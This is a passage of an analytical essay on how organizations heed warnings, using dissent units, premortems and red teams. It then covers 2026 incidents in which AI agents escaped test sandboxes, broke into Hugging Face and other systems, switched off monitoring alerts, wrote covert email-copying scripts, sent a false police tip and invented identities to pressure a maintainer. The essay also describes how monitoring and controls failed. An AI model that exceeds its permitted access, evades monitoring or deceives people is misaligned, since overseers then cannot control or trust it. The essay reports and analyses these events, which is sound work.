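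These findings are compatible with Schwenk's. An assigned critic is probably better than none, and a sincere one is better still. But Nemeth and her colleagues measured the solutions people came up with, which doesn't show that a cabinet would make a better decision.

Listeners can also have a good reason to discount an assigned critic. Someone whose job is to oppose every estimate will object whether the estimate is right or wrong, so listeners can learn only from the critic's arguments, not from the fact that the critic objected. Suppose instead that a colleague objects to 60 percent of wrong estimates and 10 percent of right ones. If listeners thought an estimate had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, her objection should raise that to 24 percent.

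Leaders can't order people to disagree sincerely, but they can look for people who already do. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave three-person groups a hidden-profile task like the one Stasser and Titus had used. The groups did better when members initially preferred different candidates, even if none had chosen the best one. Israel had sincere dissenters in both 1973 and 2023, and could have invited them to the meetings where senior officers settled the estimate.

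### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel has the best-known permanent assigned critic. According to Al Majalla, Israeli military intelligence created a department in 1974, after the Yom Kippur War, to check and contradict the assessments of its other branches. The department is nicknamed *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is true."

The unit's head reportedly warned four times in September 2023 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent notes to military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an intelligence conference on the 26th, and repeated his warning the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. He thought Hamas was alarmed by progress toward normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia and by signs that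 the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering.

The evidence for this is one letter the officer wrote on 3 December 2023, after the attack. Israel's Channel 12 quoted the letter, and later accounts rely on that broadcast. The September notes would show what he predicted. "Confrontation" could have meant rocket fire, which Israel was used to, and the published quotations do not mention an invasion, a date or a measure to take. A record of how often the unit had predicted trouble that never came would also help, but none appears to be public.

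Hanauer and Connell (2024) found in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that the unit had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists. They doubt that more staff would have helped, because the unit's readers were unwilling to be persuaded. According to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*, a former head of the unit thinks strategic warnings have to draw on every kind of source rather than on selected raw reports. That is good advice for an analyst emailing a colonel, but it doesn't explain why an official note to the whole leadership had no effect.

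Hanauer and Connell could find no request from senior leaders for an alternative analysis of Gaza until the night of the attack. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, was woken at 3:30 a.m. and told military intelligence to re-examine its information, this time doubting that Hamas wanted to avoid war. A rule that the head of intelligence must answer the unit in writing, and state what evidence would change the official estimate, would have taken almost no resources and might have made Halevi ask earlier.

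### Imagining that a plan has failed

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, the psychologist Gary Klein proposed a simpler exercise, the premortem, which any team can run in an afternoon. Team members assume that their plan has already failed and explain what went wrong. Each person writes down reasons alone, then they take turns reading them out, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. Nobody looks disloyal for finding faults, and a fact that only one person knows has a good chance of coming up. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had been silent revealed that a military planning program would not run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers then used a shortcut they already had.

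The evidence mostly concerns the first step. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington showed that people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined it had certainly happened than when they imagined it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Klein nevertheless cited the experiment as showing that people became 30 percent better at identifying reasons correctly.

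Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the full premortem exercise in 2010. They asked 178 students to use one of several methods to evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 influenza outbreak. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. After students thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar drop among 53 students judging a plan for a university security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and neither experiment could show whether the plans would have worked.

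Gallop, in *How to Catch a Black Swan*, came closer to measuring quality. The study gave teams of experienced managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in fitting a new fuse to a torpedo, and a panel of experts scored the results. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and they more often found serious risks that the real project's planners had missed. Some evidence also links premortems to better performance. In timed field exercises, teams of Army cadets committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method.

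The largest set of experiments, in Gandhi's *Problems with Premortems* (2021), is less encouraging. The participants were 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, pursuing a health goal or solving anagrams. Those who did a premortem became less confident, but they tended to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely than the other participants to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals with personal goals, so a project team with a manager responsible for the list of possible causes might do better.

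In government, a leaked premortem could also undermine support for a policy. For that reason, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) kept the premortems they ran in government to a trusted group and made no written record. They also worried that opponents would use the exercise to water a plan down. Secrecy makes people franker, but without a record nobody can check later whether anyone dealt with the weaknesses. Officials left several actions from Britain's Exercise Alice unfinished even though the exercise had produced a written list of them.

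### American red teams after 9/11

Days after the attacks of 11 September, George Tenet set up the CIA's Red Cell, a small group of analysts assigned to write papers that would make senior officials uncomfortable. The Department of Homeland Security later invited outsiders, including the thriller writer Brad Meltzer, to imagine attacks. The intelligence reform law of 2004 required the new director of national intelligence to ensure that agencies conducted red-team analysis where appropriate.

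The Red Cell's influence is hard to judge because nearly all its work is secret. WikiLeaks published two of its papers in 2010. One was about how to keep up French and German support for the war in Afghanistan, and the other was about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Micah Zenko, who interviewed many practitioners for his book *Red Team* (2015), describes senior officials who valued the group's papers. This is some evidence that officials paid attention to the papers, but little evidence that the papers changed their decisions.

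A red team can help only with the questions it is given. The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies wrote their mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies had not used their formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions.

In 2011, intelligence suggested that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. The National Counterterrorism Center had a small team review the case. The team's lowest estimate of the probability that he was there was about 40 percent, well below the lead CIA analysts' estimate. President Obama heard the disagreement and ordered the raid anyway. The review reached him in time because it concerned a decision he was about to make.

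Some red teams test defenses physically instead of writing papers, and the FAA had one before 2001. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of its leaders, told the 9/11 Commission that the team had regularly got weapons and bombs through airport security and that the agency had not acted on the results. In 2003, a federal whistleblower office reported that investigators had substantiated his claim that the FAA had badly mismanaged the program and endangered the public.

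In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, and the government reassigned the acting head of the screening agency the same day. A 96 percent failure rate is much harder to explain away than a scenario, and the news report made it hard to ignore. But screening improved more slowly, and ABC reported a failure rate of roughly 80 percent in new tests two years later.

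The US government has since cut some of its capacity to imagine long-range dangers. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that she would reduce her office's staff by more than 40 percent. She closed the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a long-range forecast published every four years. Her office said the draft of the next edition had violated analytic standards and promoted a political agenda. It did not release the draft with the announcement, so readers could not check the claim.

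*Global Trends* had been good at the first step. The 2008 edition described a pandemic of a new and highly contagious respiratory disease, and the 2017 edition included a scenario in which a pandemic in 2023 sharply reduced travel. There is little sign that either passage improved American preparations for COVID-19. Closing the group therefore removes a source of scenarios that the government was already using poorly. The group was also small and cheap, and the next danger may be one that no other office is paid to think about.

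### When dissent becomes a ritual

A formal dissent unit can make an organization less doubtful, because everyone else can assume that the unit is doing the doubting for them. James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy at the White House and the State Department, described this in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed escalating the war, and his colleagues treated him as their devil's advocate and regularly invited him to make his case. Thomson thought that airing the objections made both Ball and his colleagues feel better, but the escalation continued.

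Ball meant what he said. In his memoirs he wrote that President Johnson had started calling him the devil's advocate so that outsiders would not think the administration was divided. Ball found that the label protected him, but he resented later writers who thought he had only been playing a part. Nemeth's experiments suggest the label may also have made him less persuasive, since people are less moved by an argument when they think someone has been assigned to make it.

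We don't know how common this is. Nobody seems to have compared the amount of doubt in agencies with and without such units. Johnson might also have escalated just as quickly if Ball had kept quiet. Matt Hancock's faith in Britain's pandemic readiness board is a similar case.

Abolishing the warning specialist is risky because a duty that everyone shares is easy to neglect. The United States had a national intelligence officer for warning until 2011, when the director of national intelligence eliminated the post on the grounds that all analysts were responsible for warning, but Hanauer and Connell note that analysts get little or no training in it. It is probably better to keep the specialist and require decision-makers to respond to the specialist's warnings.

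### Protecting people who object

An organization can also make it safer for ordinary staff to give warnings. This helps most when someone already knows of a danger but is afraid to report it, or has nobody to report it to.

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The US government started one in 1976. NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report to their regulator, the FAA. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalize pilots for accidental violations that they report promptly. The system has since received more than a million reports. Airline safety has improved greatly, but the system's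 contribution is impossible to isolate because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved too.

The State Department's dissent channel lets diplomats send objections to the secretary of state without their superiors' approval. In July 2021 about two dozen staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. The Wall Street Journal reported that they asked for evacuation flights to begin by 1 August. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read the message. At the end of July the government began flying out some Afghans who had worked for it, but the mass evacuation began only when the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. The diplomats got only part of what they asked for, even though they had a protected channel and their warning and request were specific.

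Formal protection also depends on what staff see happen to others. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two top officials of the National Intelligence Council after the council contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government controlled the gang Tren de Aragua. Her office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence. Whatever the reason, an analyst with an unwelcome conclusion could easily take the dismissals as a warning. High rank is also little help. Hanauer and Connell describe how Amit Saar, the general who headed research in Israeli military intelligence, drafted an urgent letter to the prime minister in autumn 2023 about the danger of attack. His superiors gave him permission to send it after a religious holiday, and Hamas attacked on the holiday.

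### Triggers agreed in advance

Critics, premortems and safe channels mostly produce scenarios or get them heard, but many of the failures in the record happened after the scenario was known. TEPCO had calculated the height of the tsunami, and British officials had read the results of Exercise Cygnus. The Israeli failures of 1973 and 2023 are exceptions, because leaders mainly failed to believe the threat. The pattern may also be weaker than it looks, because researchers can count the reasons people give for why a plan might fail in an hour but would need years to see whether a company acted. Still, an organization that has already written down its worst scenario needs something that makes it act.

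One possibility is a trigger, a rule that commits the organization to a specific action if a specific warning sign appears. Officials can agree to the rule even if they doubt the scenario, and they do so beforehand, when nobody is tired or has just staked their reputation on the opposite view.

In *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (2006), the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests of personal plans in the form "if this happens, I will do that." People who made such plans were considerably more likely to achieve their goals than people who only had the goal, with an average difference of 0.65 standard deviations. Most of the goals were the person's own, whereas an official may not want to carry out an expensive plan.

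Aid agencies have used triggers on a larger scale. In July 2020 a forecast of severe flooding in Bangladesh released money the United Nations had already set aside, and the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 23,000 households. Ashley Pople and colleagues, in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (2021), found that these households were 36 percent less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar households that did not get the money. The payments were not randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The rule worked partly because the agencies had little left to argue about after agreeing on the budget, the list of recipients and the forecast threshold beforehand.

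A trigger tied to the wrong sign can waste a lot of money. Before 2009, several European governments had signed contracts to buy influenza vaccine if the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. The WHO defined a pandemic by how far a virus had spread, regardless of its severity. It declared swine flu a pandemic in June 2009, and the disease was mild for most people. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated about 6 million people. A contract with a second decision point, after doctors knew how dangerous the virus was, would have kept most of the protection for less money.

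Israel had part of a trigger in October 2023. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) describes a warning model for Gaza, a set of unusual activities that together would suggest what Hamas intended. When an intelligence officer known as A. heard on the night before the attack that Israeli SIM cards had come on in Gaza, he immediately consulted the model. Halevi and other senior officials discussed the cards by telephone, but no senior official concluded that Hamas was mobilizing. People still have to interpret the signs on a list, and these officials were confident that Hamas did not want a war.

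A rule could have required the duty officer to wake the border units if several dozen of the cards came on, whatever the suspected reason. If nine in ten alerts were false, the soldiers would have lost some sleep and perhaps begun to take the alarm less seriously. The attack began at about 6:30 a.m., three hours after Halevi was woken. Meir Ohayon, whose battalion was among the first to respond, said that with one hour's warning he could have closed the roads, alerted the security squads in the villages and had all his fighters outside and equipped.

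## Did AI companies fail to imagine what their own systems did in 2026?

AI companies were surprised by their own systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its newest models could find and exploit security flaws. The models ran as AI agents, which pursue a task by taking actions on computers as well as producing text. Without being told to, hundreds of agents escaped the closed environment OpenAI had set up and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. They took some internal data and four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

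Other companies then found similar cases. By 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) says Anthropic found six in which its models had got into the systems of three outside organizations, the earliest in April. Axios reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

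OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, the first under a new framework (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It disclosed four more in October, including two it rated "critical" that had taken it months to discover and report (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Its models had also entered several Australian government websites during training in June. OpenAI apologized on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities sooner, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania (*OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*).

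### Had anyone thought of it?

People in the AI industry did imagine an incident like the Hugging Face hack, according to Helen Toner, who runs a research center at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026), she writes that it is an open secret among AI developers that "an incident like this has been expected for a long time". She adds that the best engineers still don't know how to prevent one.

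Toner wrote this a week after OpenAI's disclosure, so hindsight may have affected her memory. She had also voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and she wants more outside oversight of AI companies. But Peter Wallich, formerly of the British government's AI Security Institute, gave a similar account. He told Fortune that researchers had warned for years about models choosing actions that nobody wanted, and that people had often dismissed the idea as science fiction. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, give one understandable reason for the dismissals. Some of the loudest warnings came from AI companies, which also advertise how powerful their products are when they call them dangerous.

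Evidence from before July 2026 is more useful. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. In February 2026, it published a list of behaviors to watch for, including deception and taking resources without permission. The Institute has an interest in showing that it was right, but it ran the exercises before the events of that July. The exercises do not prove that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic was worried about the same scenario.

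As a precaution, OpenAI ran its tests in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers that limit what a model's actions can affect. Someone there must have thought that a model might otherwise do damage outside the sandbox, although programmers isolate ordinary untested software for the same reason.

The best evidence that OpenAI had conceived of the danger is that a small version of it had already happened there. Earlier in 2026, the company gave some staff access to a model built to work alone for long periods. The model got around its restrictions and posted results on a public website, although it had been told to post them only to an internal channel. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the company paused access because of incidents like this. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day its investigators connected the company's own agents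 to the attack on Hugging Face.

California sued OpenAI in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because a company can expect criminals to use AI for hacking without expecting its own tests to result in any. A more relevant allegation is that OpenAI had assured the public that its sandboxes were strong enough to stop models from breaking out. If it did, it had thought of a breakout and believed it was protected. No court has tested either allegation yet.

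Some of what happened may have been new. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages, divided up the work and helped each other. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an interview in which Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called the attack "very weird and unprecedented." So the case resembles the hijackings of 2001, where several people had imagined planes being used as weapons but nobody had described the whole plot.

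AI companies and governments also seem to have associated danger with releasing a model to the public, much as the FAA associated hijacking with hostages. Toner points out that American policy concentrated on testing models before release and largely ignored what companies did with them internally. OpenAI likewise gave its public products safeguards that it left out of some internal tests. It had a reason, since a test of a model's abilities is less informative if safeguards hold the model back. But an unreleased model with fewer safeguards is more dangerous than a released one if it can reach outside systems.

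### Signs, watchers and defenses

Imagining an attack is only the first of the 9/11 Commission's four warning tasks. The others are to identify the telltale signs, watch for them and build defenses. OpenAI's record on those three tasks can be checked against the dates in its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and, for 27 June, in Axios' summary of the company's technical report.

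| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, neither of which the tests allowed | The leaders who handled the July problem did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity | Staff on call decided that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents caused an outage in an internal service | Security staff repaired the service, and the tests resumed |
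| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 19 July | Another alert reported unusual activity | It investigated and began stopping the tests |

By late May OpenAI's staff had seen an agent use the internet in a test that forbade it. This was a strong warning sign, much easier to interpret than troops gathering for an exercise. The break-in came about six weeks later. Whether the decision of 27 June was reasonable depends partly on how many similar alerts the staff received and how many of those were false. But pausing one test for a day is far less disruptive than calling up an army, so the usual defense for ignoring an alarm, that acting on it would demand too much, is weaker here.

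The split between teams also mattered. The team that handled the July outage treated it as a security fault and repaired it. If it had known what the other team saw in May, it might have asked what the agents were trying to do. Barry Turner found the same kind of split in British accident reports.

OpenAI also did not use its monitoring software on these tests. The software read its models' written reasoning and looked for misbehavior, and OpenAI used it on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI says that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That claim may be too generous, because the company had improved its monitoring for the investigation, using what it had learned from the incident, and a version from June might have missed more.

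Anthropic's case is easier to judge. The models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access, and Anthropic described the incidents as a misunderstanding with an outside partner in the tests. Only six of 141,006 runs were affected. An employee who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one, so spot checks would probably have failed. But the evidence had been in the records since April, and Anthropic found it within nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own accident, which gave Anthropic the reason it needed to search all of the runs.

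OpenAI's most interesting change to its defenses is a trigger agreed in advance for the most severe alerts. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it should stop. The new rule would have paused it if the company had rated the alert as severe enough and staff could not show in time that it was false.

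Three accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the attack, but in all of them the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. The company says that its own alert on 19 July led it to the agents, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen passwords and heard that they had already been canceled. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control.

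Nearly everything known about May and June comes from OpenAI. It asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Altman has not given sworn testimony about those two months. Senator Josh Hawley said that Altman had declined an invitation to a hearing on 30 September, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026).

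### Did speed come first?

If the companies did think of the danger, they may have ranked it below the race to release better models. The most direct evidence is The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reports that two employees emailed top executives about security months before the incident. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release its models on time.

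That is a failure at the third step, and it fits what IMF staff and TEPCO's engineers described. It also fits an older complaint at OpenAI. Since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, staff had raised concerns with the company's leaders and board about outsiders stealing its secrets, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic (NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). Those warnings are evidence about OpenAI's priorities, not about whether it foresaw runaway agents. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security.

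A company in a race can also cause an accident that harms others much more than itself. Hugging Face had to clean up its own servers, while a delay at OpenAI would have helped its rivals. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. He was also writing about the theft of secrets, but the same incentive applies to accidents.

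However, speed does not explain every decision in the table. On-call staff made the 27 June decision, and there is no published evidence that a deadline influenced them. The team that saw the signs in May might have failed to pass them on for reasons unrelated to releases. It is also hard to say that leaders ranked a danger too low if nobody had told them it was already happening.

The missing monitors are a better test because OpenAI already had the software. It now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, use tools. It introduced the requirement within weeks, so the burden was evidently manageable, and it could have done the same in June if it had thought the risk justified even a modest effort. A document showing that someone proposed monitoring and a manager refused because of the schedule would largely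 settle the matter. If nobody proposed it, the failure was closer to that of the Apollo engineers, who did not put together facts they already had.

### Perrow's normal accidents

A third explanation is that no company running such tests could have avoided accidents for long. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory behind it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people manage them. He was thinking of systems that combine two properties:

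- **Interactive complexity.** The parts can affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Small faults that are harmless alone can combine into something that nobody recognizes.
- **Tight coupling.** Each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to stop. Trouble spreads before anyone has worked out what is wrong.

At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Each problem was manageable alone, but together they damaged the core.

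By "normal" accidents, Perrow meant ones that are built into a system, even if they are rare. He thought a system had to be both complex and tightly coupled to have them. A university is complex but not tightly coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways.

A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of faults and 161,700 possible sets of three. Engineers cannot think through all of them, so some combination will surprise them even if they are imaginative. Perrow argues that adding safety devices does not necessarily help, because each device is another part that can fail or mislead the operators.

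The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies the theory to OpenAI and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988. The worm was a student's program meant to measure the early internet, but it spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 machines, some 10 percent of the total. That accident led to the first permanent team for computer emergencies. The essay accepts that such accidents are inevitable and argues that society should welcome the ones it can learn from. Perrow drew the harsher lesson that people should consider redesigning or abandoning technologies that produce such accidents.

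Complexity does describe OpenAI's tests quite well. Hundreds of agents shared internal services and influenced each other in ways the company did not understand until afterward. A later discovery also supports Perrow's doubts about safety devices. According to California's lawsuit, as described in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

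Tight coupling fits much less well. During the attack, the agents worked faster than people could follow, but OpenAI had about six weeks between the first signs and the break-in. It could also stop a test at any time without causing harm, whereas a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after its operators shut it down. The tests were interrupted in early July, and OpenAI chose to restart them.

Perrow later argued that the Challenger disaster was not a normal accident, because engineers had recognized the danger and managers had overruled them. By that standard, the emails from OpenAI's employees are evidence against applying his theory to that company's case, at least if they described the weaknesses that the agents later exploited. Anthropic's case fits the theory even less well, because a misunderstanding about whether a test was connected to the internet is an ordinary mistake that a checklist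 could catch.

OpenAI's defense is related to Perrow's idea. Its spokesman said the lawsuit singles the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". Accidents at several companies suggest that one careless manager is not the whole explanation, but competition would explain them just as well as Perrow's idea does, because companies in the same race have the same reasons to hurry. A laboratory that ran similar tests without commercial pressure would be a useful comparison, and the British AI Security Institute comes close. It saw 17 unauthorized actions by agents in its own tests, but it had deliberately allowed internet access, so its record can't settle the question.

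California says OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If staff knew about many of these incidents before July, the company kept going despite a long series of near misses. If it found most of them later by searching old records, as Anthropic did, the main failure was that nobody had been looking for them.

### The pauses

OpenAI also took several steps that suggest it was not indifferent to the danger. Before the attack on Hugging Face, it had paused its long-running model. It restored limited access only after writing new tests based on what the model had done wrong and building a monitor that could interrupt the model's work. Staff had evidently taken a near miss seriously. But the lesson was not applied widely enough, and other models were meanwhile being tested without comparable monitoring.

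In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). It attributed this to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety framework. It also wrote that it needed a broader approach than that framework provided. At the end of September it announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing security problems, according to a Romanian business site (Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*). SMARTmania reports that OpenAI also paused training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards were ready.

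OpenAI says that its work on safeguards significantly delayed its research, and a company in a close race loses ground as well as money when it holds back a model. These decisions are good evidence against the idea that its leaders simply dismissed the danger or would always put speed first. They are weaker evidence about what the leaders believed in June, because all but the first pause came after the attack, when state attorneys general were already asking for records and customers were asking whether they could trust the company. The first pause is therefore the most informative. It suggests that OpenAI could act on an incident it recognized as dangerous but did not recognize the danger in the signs of May and June. The airlines that learned only from obvious near misses had the same problem.

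Incidents continued after the pauses. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that some weeks earlier an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them (Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*). The same month OpenAI agreed to give four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to its unreleased models and internal records. It hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). This access should help with dangers that nobody at the company has thought of. It would have helped less with the signs of late May, which OpenAI's own staff had already seen, unless the outsiders could also make someone with the power to stop a test respond to those signs.

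## How have governments treated warnings about AI?

The four steps apply to governments as well as companies, but a government can be at a different step for each AI danger people have warned about. Criminals or hostile states may use AI to attack computer systems. AI agents may break into systems without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. Companies may build AI that designs its own successors until nobody can control it. By December 2026, the American, British and Australian governments had done the most about hackers who use AI. They had started to prepare for agents that break into systems on their own only after it had happened, and they had produced little more than speeches and proposals on self-improving AI.

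### The United States

Throughout 2025 the White House took a hands-off approach to AI companies, according to Toner. In February 2026 it also helped stop a Utah bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

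In June President Trump changed course with an executive order that asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order made this voluntary, but Toner thinks the White House was in effect requiring it. She links the change to AI's growing ability to help human hackers. The government finalized its testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge how good the tests were.

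Such tests do not cover models that a company uses only internally, so Toner suggests running them every quarter on the best model inside each company. Congress has been slow to see the problem. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems offered to customers, and only incidents outside "structured testing". It might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

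Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord instead. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, outside auditors, and a board committee to review the audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that it has no formal means of enforcement.

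In October Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, after a practice version of the form failed to load. It also disclosed that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip in July, which the company had not noticed until late September. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on handling them, which *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes in detail. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is affected. They also ask companies to share near misses.

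This is an advance, but its success depends on how candid the companies are. Hoefer warns that an honest report would be as useful to a prosecutor as to an engineer. American aviation dealt with this problem by having NASA, not the regulator, collect pilots' reports. The Super Intelligence Force's arrangement is less reassuring because one of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission and has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies.

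The White House has asked for tests, so it evidently believes that AI can be dangerous and has passed the second step. It has mostly stopped at the third because it ranks the danger below keeping American companies ahead. Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, writes in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the Force's stated purpose is to ensure that America continues to lead the world in AI. The Force also has to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the start of February 2027.

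Voters may change that ranking. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. This is unusual because voters rarely notice spending on prevention, but the question doesn't separate fear of AI from dislike of data centers. Lau, Frame and colleagues also report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees.

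The American government can act quickly when a warning comes with a definite remedy. In early December, its cybersecurity agencies and eight large technology companies urged everyone to switch rapidly to encryption that quantum computers cannot break, after recent advances in cryptography and hacking. In *AI #197*, the newsletter writer thezvi called this a big deal but put off a full account until the situation was clearer. Only a week or two earlier, the Bank of England had described codebreaking by quantum computers as a longer-term risk.

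### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute employs more than a hundred technical experts to test the most advanced models and produce warnings. In August it published a report on unauthorized actions by agents in its own tests. In the most serious case, as the Institute for Security and Technology describes it, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to put pressure on its maintainer, who noticed and refused the code. The AI Security Institute called this the first clear appearance of such autonomy and deception in a real-world setting without specific prompting.

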